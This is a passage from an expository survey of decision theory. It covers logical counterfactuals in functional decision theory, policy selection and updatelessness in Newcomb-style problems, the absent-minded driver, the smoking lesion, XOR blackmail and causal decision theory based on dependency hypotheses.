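In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses, the one that searches the list. If she imagines replacing only her own function, the prediction doesn't change and she takes both boxes. For the prediction to change too, she must imagine that everyone who models her real function gets the answer the replacement would give. But then she is again supposing that her real function behaves in a way it doesn't.

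### Where the logical graph comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid defining counterpossibles by assuming that the agent already has a graph of what depends on each logical variable, to which she can apply the ordinary do operator. Pearl worked out how to infer the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding such a method perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

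The agent would first have to find her own algorithm in a world made of molecules. Soares and Fallenstein ask how she would recognise it in an opponent whose program was written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. She would also have to decide which other facts about the world depend on the algorithm, which isn't always clear even in a short example.

Soares and Levinstein discuss an agent who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she very much wants to live and is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If being a psychopath consists in how one would act in various circumstances, it depends on the output of her decision procedure. Pressing the button would then make her a psychopath, so she refrains. If psychopathy is instead a condition that partly controls her acts, she should hold it fixed.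 Soares and Levinstein find the first reading more natural, but admit the graph can be drawn in several ways.

Demski defends FDT by pointing out that CDT also takes its graph as given, and suggests that logical structure might even be easier to learn than causal structure. For example, a robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might conclude that it controls the simulation before it works out that the two run on separate computers.

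The robot could well reach that conclusion, but its evidence wouldn't justify it. Perfect agreement fits the causal graph as well as the logical one, as it does for the twins that MacDermott and colleagues describe. Demski concedes that if ordinary methods did produce a logical graph, they would do so by accident, with no principle behind it.

### Which function a machine computes

Even a perfect method for learning the graph would fail if there were no fact about which graph is correct, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. For 6288 + 1048, the foreign one displays −7336.

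If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign machine computes the negative of the sum, so the two calculators compute different functions. If people in the other country write positive numbers with a minus sign, both machines compute the sum and only the notation differs. The circuits do not determine which reading is correct. MacAskill concludes that it is equally arbitrary whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, so FDT makes no definite recommendation.

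One commenter replied that the machines need only be *isomorphic*, meaning that one can translate the workings of each into those of the other without losing structure. If a French simulation of the agent outputs "deux boîtes" whenever she would take two boxes, she can pair the two outputs and compare the matching pairs. The simulation may also run more slowly or use more power, but these differences don't affect the payoffs.

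This answers the calculator example well. Both displays depend on the sum however one reads the minus sign, so a graph can have an arrow from the sum to each display. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's conduct also fixes the translation, because she fills the box after one output and leaves it empty after the other.

But the reply doesn't limit the number of translations. On most accounts, a physical system runs an algorithm if some mapping connects the system's states to the algorithm's steps, and a complicated system allows many such mappings. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match the FDT algorithm. An agent who imagined a different output would then have to imagine a different economy, and the effects of that change could outweigh the payoffs she was trying to compare. Demski agrees that a successful account must not have this consequence.

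The agent also has to decide how finely to describe herself. A *function* only pairs inputs with outputs, while an *algorithm* is a procedure for computing the outputs from the inputs. Adding in columns and counting up one at a time are different algorithms for the same function, addition. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence in terms of functions, but Soares and Levinstein also write about copies of an algorithm.

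Neither an algorithm nor a function picks out the right set of copies. If the agent identifies herself with her algorithm, a twin who weighs the same reasons in a different order doesn't count as a copy. If she identifies herself with a function, the order doesn't matter, but the function includes outputs for situations that neither twin will ever meet, so twins who would bet on different horses compute different functions even if they reason identically about prisoner's dilemmas. If she compares only outputs in the present decision, a rock with "cooperate" painted on it counts as a copy of a cooperative agent, even though the paint would still have read "cooperate" if she had defected.

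A machine's past behaviour can't settle which function it computes either, because any calculator has displayed only finitely many answers, and many different functions fit all of them. If it one day shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, it may have added incorrectly, or it may have correctly computed something other than addition. Yudkowsky and Soares need this distinction because they say that a prediction must match the act only insofar as the predictor makes no errors. One could ask a calculator's manufacturer what it was supposed to do, but human beings have no manufacturer.

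One of Demski's two replies to MacAskill is that we need facts about computation anyway, because if minds are computations, whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain computes. But needing such facts for two purposes doesn't show that they exist, and an account of computation that identified suffering might not group agents together in the way a decision requires.

Demski's other reply is that logical counterfactuals may be subjective, as probabilities are for many Bayesians. An agent's own model would then determine which systems compute her function, so she would not have to discover this. This makes FDT usable. But two agents with the same evidence could face the same predictor, and one could let the prediction vary with her output while the other held it fixed, without either making a mistake. The instruction to set the output would not determine which of them should take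 one box. Demski accepts that this extra indeterminacy is a drawback.

### Taylor's two alternatives

Taylor thinks the search for logical counterfactuals is misguided and offers two ways to do without them. She starts with a robot that learns that its source code is A and then chooses act X over act Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. To say that it could have done Y while its code was still A, the robot has to imagine A returning Y on observations for which A returns X.

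Her first alternative is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what follows if it does X or if it does Y, and pick the option with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows that it did X, every statement beginning "if I did Y" becomes trivially true and therefore uninformative.

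This removes the impossible worlds but leaves the five and ten problem, because an agent may become certain of its act too early. Taylor thinks a nonrealist would probably need a special rule for this, such as doing anything that one has proved one will not do. She also sees a problem with judging other people's decisions. An observer with more computing power may already know what an agent will do while the question is still open for the agent. The two could then disagree about whether the agent chose well, with no common standard for settling it.

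The second alternative, which Taylor came to prefer, is *policy-dependent source code*. If the robot had done Y, its programmers would have written some other program, B, instead of A, and the robot would have seen B when it looked at its code. The supposition therefore has implications about the past, but it isn't contradictory. A proof that A returns X no longer stops the robot from considering Y, because the robot doesn't expect to be running A if it does Y. The spurious proof in the five and ten problem therefore does no harm.

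A commenter objected that worlds in which the programmers wrote something else might differ from ours in many other ways. Suppose a robot has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always paid $10 and right $5. To consider going right, it must imagine a robot with the same history whose code makes an exception on this turn. Such robots might tend to exist in strange worlds, and in some of those worlds going right might pay $100. The robot could then keep going right to resemble a luckier one, and never learn that left pays more.

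Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is stranger, because one then has to imagine that a program built to maximise its payoff looks at $10 and $5 and correctly picks $5. She found it easier to believe that the program was not a perfect maximiser. She acknowledged that her theory is not yet worked out, but argued that it has better prospects than logical counterfactuals, which are incoherent from the start.

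Taylor's proposal avoids the impossible premise, but setting the output is no longer an intervention, because the robot also revises its beliefs about its code, its programmers and whatever led them to write it. An intervention would leave the causes of the output alone. Taylor compares the resulting difficulty to the smoking problem and expects her theory to have much in common with EDT. If a gene shaped the smoker's decision procedure, imagining a different choice could mean imagining a different gene, and the smoker would again have a reason to quit.

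## Choosing a whole policy instead of one act

An agent that sets its output decides what to do given what it has just observed. It could instead set its policy, which means deciding all at once what to do for every observation it might make. FDT in its usual form combines setting a policy with setting a logical variable, so the two are easy to confuse, but an agent can do either without the other.

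The twin prisoner's dilemma tests only whether the variable is physical or logical, because neither player observes anything before choosing and a policy therefore contains just one response. MacDermott and colleagues note that the same is true of the "twin" version of any game in which each player makes a single choice without observing anything first. The physical and logical graphs of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes are identical, so that problem tests only whether the agent chooses a single response or a whole policy.

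### Seeing the full box

In the transparent-box problem, a policy specifies what to do if box B is full and what to do if it is empty. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about how the agent would respond to a full box. Before the agent looks, the four possible policies have these values:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
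| Take only B | Take only B | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 when box B contains the million and take it otherwise. But an agent who compares policies may not choose this one. If she sees that box B is full and conditions on that fact before comparing policies, her response to an empty box no longer matters. Every policy of taking both boxes when B is full is then worth $1,001,000, and every other policy is worth $1,000,000.

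She could instead ignore what she has seen but still set her act. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, whatever her probability *q* that the box is full, as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

| | Conditions on seeing the full box | Does not condition on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the act | Only B: $1,000,000. Both: $1,001,000 | Only B: $1,000,000 × *q*. Both: $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 |
| Sets the policy | Only B: $1,000,000. Both: $1,001,000 | Only B: $990,010. Both: $11,000 |

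The agent leaves the $1,000 only if she both sets her policy and stops conditioning on her observation, so MacDermott and colleagues prefer the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection". Setting the policy alone makes no difference here, although it does change CDT's advice in the original Newcomb's problem.

The problem also makes sense only if the predictor predicts a policy. Suppose she filled box B whenever she predicted that the agent would take one box, without specifying what the agent would see. An agent who took one box only if the million was missing would then prove every prediction wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the agent's policy. This is a good reason to include the policy in the graph, but it doesn't show that the agent should set the policy, since a CDT agent can use the same graph and set her act instead.

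### Two numbered copies

Wei Dai moved to policies for a different reason. His original updateless decision theory took the agent's observation as an input and looked for the best output for it, taking into account everything that followed logically from each output. He then found a simple problem that this method could not solve.

Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. What should copy 1 suppose about copy 2 when it considers choosing A?

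If copy 1 supposes that choosing A would make copy 2 choose A, then by symmetry it should suppose the same about B, and both options look worthless. If it supposes that copy 2 would do the opposite, both options are worth $10, so it might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

Dai's solution was to have each copy ignore its number at first and compare the four complete policies. Two of them, "A if 1, B if 2" and "B if 1, A if 2", earn the money. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and choose the same policy. Each then looks up the policy's response for its own number.

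Dai's agent sets its observation aside, but it doesn't need to in this case. Copy 1 could condition on having the number 1 and still choose the policy that both copies follow, because its own number gives it no information about what the other copy will do. It does need a variable that covers both responses, and it needs to interpret that variable logically, since changing the policy on one machine would have no physical effect on the other. With transparent boxes, the physical interpretation is enough, but the agent has to ignore what she sees.

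Dai pointed out that his solution depends on the agents having the same source code and preferences. In his example, reasoning about logical correlations had failed for two copies of one agent, and he took this as a sign that it might not be enough to bring different agents to a good and fair outcome.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver in a bar who is planning her late-night trip home. If she leaves the highway at the first intersection, she ends up in a dangerous area, worth 0. If she leaves at the second, she gets home, worth 4. If she passes both, she must spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The intersections look the same, and she won't remember whether she has already passed one, so she can't tell the two choices apart.

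If she can't randomise, she should plan to continue, which is worth 1, because a plan to exit would take her off at the first intersection. But when she reaches an intersection, she knows she planned to continue, so she thinks she is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting now seems to be worth half of 4, or 2, so she wants to change her plan, even though her preferences are the same and she always knew she would reach an intersection.

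The conflict remains if she can randomise. Let *p* be the probability that she continues at each intersection. From the bar, the plan is worth

4 × *p* × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, which gives a value of 4/3. Now suppose she has reached an intersection and believes with probability α that it is the first. If it is, the whole trip is still ahead of her. If it is the second, she gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing. Choosing a new *p* for the rest of the trip is therefore worth

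α × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α) × (4 − 3*p*)

A driver who follows the original plan reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so Piccione and Rubinstein set α, her probability of being at the first, at 3/5. If she holds that belief fixed, the formula is highest at *p* = 1/3, and changing to 1/3 seems to raise her expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5. But a driver who used 1/3 at both intersections would average only 1, the same as if she never exited.

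The belief that led her to choose 1/3 is also now wrong, because someone who continues a third of the time should be 3/4 confident, not 3/5, that she is at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore look for a plan that is best given the beliefs it implies. Her confidence α must equal 1/(1 + *p*), where *p* is her probability of continuing, and the best *p* for a given α is (7α − 3)/(6α). Both conditions hold only when *p* is 4/9 and α is 9/13. A driver with this plan has no reason to change it on the road, but its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is only 32/27, or about 1.19.

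She could also let α change with *p* while she compares her options. *The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008) shows that the value then becomes (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest at about 0.53. A reader of a LessWrong post on the problem pointed out that maximising this quantity is a mistake, because a trip that reaches both intersections is counted twice but has only one payoff. The numerator is exactly twice the value of the plan, because only trips that reach the second intersection have a nonzero payoff. The denominator is the average number of intersections the driver reaches. She is therefore maximising her average payoff per intersection, but she wants the highest average payoff per trip.

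### Changing one choice at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They hold that the driver controls only her choice at the intersection where she is, so she should treat her choice at the other one as given. Suppose she expects to continue with probability *c* at the other intersection, and is considering continuing with probability *b* at this one. Schwarz gives the value as

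(4*b* − 6*bc* + 4*c*) / (1 + *c*)

If *c* is less than 2/3, she should continue with probability 1, and if it is more, she should exit with probability 1. But she knows that she will reason the same way at both intersections, so always continuing would make *c* equal to 1 and always exiting would make it 0, which contradicts the assumption in each case. When *c* is exactly 2/3, every choice has an expected value of 8/5, so she has no reason to depart from the original plan.

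| What the driver chooses | Her belief that she is at the first intersection | Probability of continuing | Value from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan, from the bar | Not needed | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Both choices | Fixed at 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Both choices, with a belief that fits the result | 9/13 | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Both choices, with a belief that changes with each option | 1/(1 + *p*) | 0.53 | 1.28 |
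| This choice only, with the other fixed at 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 is stable | 1.33 |

Piccione and Rubinstein had considered the same method and proved that the best plan always passes this test, but they didn't think it was the only reasonable way to describe the driver. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997), they respond to the objection that she would need some mysterious psychic process to control a later choice by what she does now. They ask what process could make her believe that changing her choice now tells her nothing about what she will do later in identical circumstances.

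They also propose a test in which a program calculates the rational probability of continuing at each intersection, then offers the driver a chance to replace it permanently with another. If she maximises expected utility and expects to have accepted the program's answer at any earlier intersection, she will sometimes replace it, unless the answer is 4/9. (They print 5/9, which is the probability of exiting.) They concede that one can devise a different test that 4/9 would fail.

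Even if one accepts Aumann and colleagues' view of control, their method can confirm the plan to continue with probability 2/3 but gives the driver no reason to choose 2/3 in the first place. Once she is sure that *c* is 2/3, all her options are equally good. Schwarz asks how she could then be certain that she will choose 2/3 at the other intersection, where she will also be indifferent.

A choice can also be stable without being the best. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, someone makes two choices and forgets the first before making the second. Going right both times is better than going left both times, but someone who expects to go left at one point does best to go left at the other. She can avoid the worse outcome by choosing the two moves together.

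Wei Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), the LessWrong post mentioned above, asks why the driver shouldn't remember or recalculate the best plan at each intersection and carry it out. Under updateless decision theory, she does this. If she can't randomise, she continues, while the method of Aumann and colleagues gives no stable answer. Dai acknowledged as a drawback that his theory never uses the probability that she is at the first intersection. She surely has some opinion about where she is, and it seems odd that this should be irrelevant to whether she exits.

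### Beliefs that change without news

An agent's beliefs about where she is can change her valuations without making her plan a mistake. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry 1997) replaces the driver with a passenger who has no control over the car, which continues with probability 1/2 at each of two identical intersections. At the start, the chance that the car will pass both is 1/4. At an intersection, the passenger thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is the first and a 1/3 chance that it is the second, so she puts the chance that the car will pass both at 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

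Suppose she can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both intersections. She should refuse it at the start, where it loses $5 on average, but buy it at an intersection, where it seems to gain $3.33. The two offers differ because at an intersection she may already be at the second, where the ticket is a good bet. A policy of buying one at every intersection gains $5 per trip on average, so the plan she makes at the start agrees with her later choice.

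Schwarz thinks the driver's conflict comes from how she forms her beliefs, and that it disappears if she divides her confidence differently. Suppose a trip passes the first intersection with probability *p*. On his view, a driver at an intersection should also have confidence *p* that she is on such a trip, and should divide that confidence equally between the two intersections. If she then lets both choices vary together, the value of her options is 4*p* − 3*p*², the same as in the bar. She can therefore condition on having reached an intersection before she chooses her policy, and still continue with probability 2/3.

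But this solution requires strange beliefs about chance. If she learned that she was at the first intersection, she would think a coin with a known 2/3 chance of landing on "continue" had only a 1/2 chance of doing so. Piccione and Rubinstein also found that beliefs of this kind can lead to bad bets. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone passes one checkpoint or two identical ones. At each checkpoint, she gives probability 1/2 to being on the one-checkpoint route, so she will accept a bet that pays $1.10 if she is and costs $1 if she isn't. She wins $1.10 half the time but loses $2 the other half, because she takes the bet at both checkpoints.

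### Binding and sequences of choices

The driver has difficulty because she must decide again on the road. If she could lock in her decision at the bar, choosing the plan would be an ordinary act with ordinary effects. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two ways to understand this ability. An agent might have extra options, each leading directly to the outcome of some complete course of action, or she might have the willpower to carry out whatever she plans.

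Willpower alone does not help an agent who follows standard decision theory. If she plans to do what the theory recommends at each step, she would have done it anyway, and if she plans something else, she no longer follows the theory. Meacham therefore uses the term "binding" for the extra options.

He illustrates their value with a case that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne devised in 2004, which involves neither a predictor nor memory loss. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. Each piece is worth its fraction of the apple to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which subtracts 10 from her total.

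Accepting this piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does with the others, and it does not affect whether she accepts infinitely many. If she treats her choices as independent, she accepts every piece and ends up with a payoff of −9. If she could bind herself, she would accept some large finite number and stay in Eden. An agent that chooses one act at a time cannot represent that option, because the harm comes from the whole series and not from any single piece.

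Arntzenius and his co-authors blamed Eve's inability to bind herself, not her theory. Meacham generalises this as the *Binding Principle*, which holds that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if the result arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects the principle. Because followers of CDT would bind themselves to one-boxing in advance if they could, the principle would also protect CDT from the complaint that they leave Newcomb's problem poorer.

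An agent that binds itself still intervenes on its own act, which is now the adoption of a policy that causes its later choices. An updateless agent evaluates policies even when no such act is available. Eve could decide to stop after the hundredth piece, but at the next one she will have the same reason to accept it as before, unless she continues to evaluate the plan as a whole.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter studied series of choices more generally in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015). They found that EDT extends naturally in two ways to an agent that alternates between acting and observing. At each step, the agent can condition on its next act alone or on its policy for all its remaining acts. CDT has only one natural extension. Even the policy version of EDT takes the agent's past observations as given, so it isn't updateless.

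### Environments that depend on the policy

Researchers call an environment *policy-dependent* if its rewards or later states depend directly on the agent's policy. For example, other drivers may adjust to how a self-driving car usually behaves, and a predictor may respond to an act that never happens. Most work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, assumes instead that the environment responds only to what the agent does.

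Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent for such environments. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several models, it judges each policy by how well that policy would do under the worst of them.

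In one experiment, the agent faced Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. It chose a probability *w* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy *k* read that policy and predicted one-boxing with probability *w*(2*k* − 1) + (1 − *k*). The agent's expected reward was therefore

10 × [*w*(2*k* − 1) + (1 − *k*)] + (1 − *w*)

Raising *w* increases this as long as *k* is above 0.55. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above that level and two when it was below. This was expected because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and made the prediction a function of the variable the agent was choosing. The experiment shows that such an agent can work, but gives no independent reason to model the decision as a choice of that variable.

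The infra-Bayesian method of updating bears more directly on transparent boxes. An ordinary Bayesian who learns that something hasn't happened stops counting the value she would have received if it had, while an infra-Bayesian agent keeps that value as a fixed amount and adds it to what it can still expect.

One policy is to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Before the agent looks, $990,000 of this policy's value comes from the case where the box is full and $10 from the case where it is empty. When the agent sees that the box is full, ordinary conditioning discards the $10 and rescales the rest to $1,000,000. An infra-Bayesian update keeps both amounts, so their total remains $990,010. For the policy of always taking both boxes, the update keeps $10,010 from the full case and $990 from the empty case, for a total of $11,000. The agent then rescales its values.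 If it does so in the same way for both policies, it accounts for what it saw without changing their ranking, so it still leaves the $1,000 behind. Aryal and colleagues did not test this in Newcomb's problem, where their agent had nothing to learn.

### Giving up a known gain

The main objection to updateless choice is that it can require an agent to accept a certain loss because of a possibility she knows is not actual. With transparent boxes, she sees $1,001,000 and takes only $1,000,000, because a policy of taking it all would probably have led to an empty box. But the box in front of her is full, and it will stay full if she takes the other $1,000.

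Defenders reply by asking what she would have committed herself to beforehand. MacDermott and colleagues point out that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves in advance to leaving the $1,000 if they saw the million, since this would raise their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. An agent able to rewrite its own code would have the same reason to make itself leave the $1,000. Someone who acts as she would have committed herself to act can get the same result without making a commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as an advantage of FDT that its agents don't need binding commitments, because they can adopt the best disposition "on the fly".

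A causal theorist can accept all of this except the conclusion. A commitment made before the prediction would have influenced it, and the agent would have made that commitment without knowing what was in the box. Now the prediction is in the past and she can see the money. A defender of choosing policies can correctly reply that agents who reason like the causal theorist hardly ever see a full box. But this reply relies on comparing policies by their average results across full and empty boxes, and the two sides disagree about whether she should still use that average after seeing a full one.

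The absent-minded driver better supports keeping to a plan. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest, as a minimal principle of rationality, that someone who has chosen the best plan needn't check it again unless her information or preferences change. The driver was certain to reach an intersection, so arriving at one gives her no reason to reconsider. But an agent who sees a full box has learned something she could not have been sure of beforehand. One can therefore accept that the driver should follow her plan and still think the other agent should take the $1,000.

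An updateless agent also can't ignore everything she has learned. The figure of $990,010 depends on the predictor's 99 per cent record and on the rule for filling the box, and she had to learn both. MacDermott and colleagues build these facts into the model and treat only the contents of the box as an observation. That division is natural when someone has written the problem down. Otherwise, the agent would have to decide which past observations to treat as background and which to set aside, and her choice of policy could depend on that decision.

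## Deciding without interventions

Agents who set their act, state, output or policy all begin by cutting that variable off from its causes. An evidential agent instead judges how good the news would be that she had taken each option, by conditioning on that news. Since she never intervenes, she may seem not to need to choose a variable to intervene on.

### Why the level seems not to matter

In the combined graph from earlier, an agent who learns her act can also infer her physical state and her output. Conditioning on any of the three therefore gives the same probabilities for everything else, and in each case she takes one box and cooperates with her twin.

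This works because the act is a perfect sign of the state. Suppose instead that one time in ten, a twitch makes the agent's hand do the opposite of what her state would normally produce. The predictor reads her state without error, and the agent initially thinks her two possible states are equally likely. Box B can hold only $1,000, the same as box A.

| What she conditions on | One-box | Two-box |
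|---|---|---|
| Her act | $900 | $1,100 |
| Her state | $1,100 | $900 |

If she learns that she takes one box, there is a 90 per cent chance that she is in a one-boxing state and that box B is full. Taking both boxes gets her the $1,000 in box A and a 10 per cent chance of another $1,000. But being in a one-boxing *state* guarantees that box B is full, and one time in ten the twitch makes her take box A as well. So even an agent who only conditions has to decide whether to condition on her act or her state, at least when the act is an unreliable guide to the state that produced it.

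### The smoking lesion

Conditioning also keeps correlations that seem foolish to act on. The usual example is the smoking lesion, which is related to Fisher's hypothesis about smoking. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and causes fatal lung cancer in 99 per cent of those who have it. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000.

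Let *s* be the probability that she has the lesion given that she smokes, and *r* the probability that she has it given that she refrains. For an evidential agent, the options are worth:

Smoke: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (0.99 − 0.98*s*)

Refrain: $1,000,000 × (0.99 − 0.98*r*)

She refrains whenever *s* exceeds *r* by more than 1/980, about a tenth of a percentage point. She gives up $1,000 for good news about the state of her arteries, which refraining can't change.

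Ellery Eells offered evidential theorists a reply, now called the *tickle defence*. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, the agent can notice that want (the "tickle") before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about her arteries, so *s* equals *r* and she smokes.

The LessWrong post *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* argues that something similar happens in every realistic case of this kind. Critics have said, for instance, that an evidential agent should avoid the doctor, because people who visit doctors are more likely to be ill. The post asks what odds someone already in the waiting room would accept on being ill. If she wouldn't bet as though her decision to come were evidence of illness, she doesn't believe the probabilities in the story. Those probabilities may describe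 people who chose without thinking about decision theory.

This is a good defence of EDT's advice about doctors. But as Yudkowsky and Soares note, the version of EDT that recommends smoking also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, by the reasoning that led Eells to two-boxing. What the agent should do in that problem then depends on how well she knows herself. She chooses as if she were setting her state or her output if she has little self-knowledge, and as if she were setting her act if she has more. If she is certain what she will do, she cannot use EDT to compare her options, because conditional probability is undefined for an option with probability zero.

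In the discussion beneath the post, its author adds that EDT and CDT agree again if the agent locates herself in a logical node that has no causes in the graph, because conditioning on such a node gives the same result as setting it. But this requires her to decide which node she is.

### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares think EDT has a weakness that the tickle defence can't repair, and XOR blackmail is an example ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both"). A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A blackmailer who is honest and predicts her behaviour perfectly finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 in just two cases: she has no termites and will pay when she gets the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all of this.

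| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay on getting a letter | No letter: −$1,000,000 | Letter: −$1,000 |
| She would refuse on getting a letter | Letter: −$1,000,000 | No letter: $0 |

If the letter arrives, paying is proof that she has no termites and refusing is proof that she has them. An evidential agent compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays. A causal agent reasons that paying won't remove any termites, so she refuses.

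Introspection doesn't help the evidential agent here, because the letter connects the termites with what she does, not with an earlier desire that she could notice and set aside. Unless she is already certain what she will do, learning that she pays would still mean learning that her house is sound.

Now suppose she chooses a policy before any letter arrives, when she thinks the probability of termites is *t*. A policy of paying is worth −$1,000,000 × *t* − $1,000 × (1 − *t*), and a policy of refusing is worth −$1,000,000 × *t*. If *t* is 1 per cent, paying is worth −$10,990 and refusing −$10,000. Her policy has no bearing on whether she has termites, only on whether the letter arrives when she has them or when she doesn't. An evidential agent therefore refuses if she conditions on her policy before reading the letter, but pays if she conditions on her act after reading it.

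Both agents use conditional probabilities without intervening on anything. They start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have already conditioned on when they compare their options. Someone using EDT doesn't have to choose between act, state and output when each reveals the others, but still has to choose between an act and a policy.

### Averaging over dependency hypotheses

Causal advice doesn't require interventions either. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms each devised a version of CDT, two of the four early versions that Armendt lists, in which the agent conditions on her ordinary act. Their approach is easiest to understand beside EDT's:

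Evidential value of *a* = Σ P(K | *a*) × V(*a*, K)

Causal value of *a* = Σ P(K) × V(*a*, K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, and V(*a*, K) is the expected value of the outcome given the act and the hypothesis. The formulas differ only in their weights, which vary with the act for an evidential agent but stay fixed for a causal agent, as in Stern's formula.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment explains why fixed weights are attractive, using an argument that goes back to Nozick. If the agent knew what was in box B, she would take both boxes, whether it was full or empty. She can foresee this without knowing the contents, and it seems sensible to defer to a better-informed version of herself. The causal formula averages the valuations of these better-informed selves.

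In the smoking problem, the hypotheses are that the agent has the lesion and that she doesn't, and smoking is worth $1,000 more than abstaining under each. In XOR blackmail, refusing to pay saves $1,000 with or without termites. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing gains $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. The theory also avoids Schwarz's objection that some acts leave no room for an intervention.

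But the formula gives this advice only if the agent divides up the possibilities in the right way. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time and a probability *q* that box B is full, three ways of dividing them give these values:

| Hypotheses | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Box B is full; box B is empty | $1,000,000 × *q* | $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 |
| The prediction is right; the prediction is wrong | $990,000 | $11,000 |
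| A single hypothesis about the predictor's reliability | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A causal theorist has a reason to prefer the first row. The contents of the box don't depend causally on how many boxes the agent takes, but whether the prediction is right does, because the prediction has already been made and her choice will make it right or wrong. A single hypothesis about reliability also doesn't specify what she would receive from each act.

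This reason assumes that the options are acts. Suppose they are physical states instead, as they are for Salamon's innards agent. The predictor has examined the agent's state, so the contents of the box depend causally on the option, and "box B is full" can't be a dependency hypothesis. Whether the predictor misreads the state doesn't depend on which state it is, so the second row becomes the right division. The same formula then recommends taking one box.

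Changing the meaning of "depends" has a similar effect. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) adopt Lewis's framework partly because it doesn't commit them to any particular analysis of causation. If one went further and counted subjunctive dependence as well, the contents of the box would depend on the agent's decision, and applying the formula to ordinary acts would give FDT's advice.

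Even within ordinary causation, the theorist has to choose between two kinds of dependence, what an act would cause and what it would change. Kment imagines that an agent and her neighbour Mary each have a button. The first press of the day will make the world better tomorrow, and later presses do nothing. Mary will certainly press hers tonight. If the agent presses first, she will cause the improvement, but the world will improve just as much if she doesn't. Since she cares only whether the world improves, she has no reason to press. Dependency hypotheses therefore have to record what her act would change.

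Theorists also have to choose what counts as an act. Schwarz argues that Lewis's definition of an option needs amending so that no option includes an unknown fact outside the agent's control.

### Small miracles

If dependency hypotheses describe what would change, the agent needs to know what the world would be like if she acted differently. Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT uses such counterfactuals directly, weighting each outcome by the agent's confidence that it would follow if she did the act. Lewis's 1979 account of how to evaluate these counterfactuals is the most influential.

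Lewis considers the possible worlds in which the act happens and asks what is true in those most similar to the actual world. Under determinism, the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, so a world in which the agent acts differently must have a different past or different laws. For Lewis, the most similar worlds match ours until shortly before the act. They then diverge through a *small miracle*, a tiny local violation of our laws, and obey our laws afterwards.

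*Causal Decision Theory is false* gives an example in which Richard Nixon doesn't press the button on his washing machine. The nearest world in which he does press it might be one where a single extra neuron fires in his brain. He then presses the button in the normal way, and his clothes are ready an hour later.

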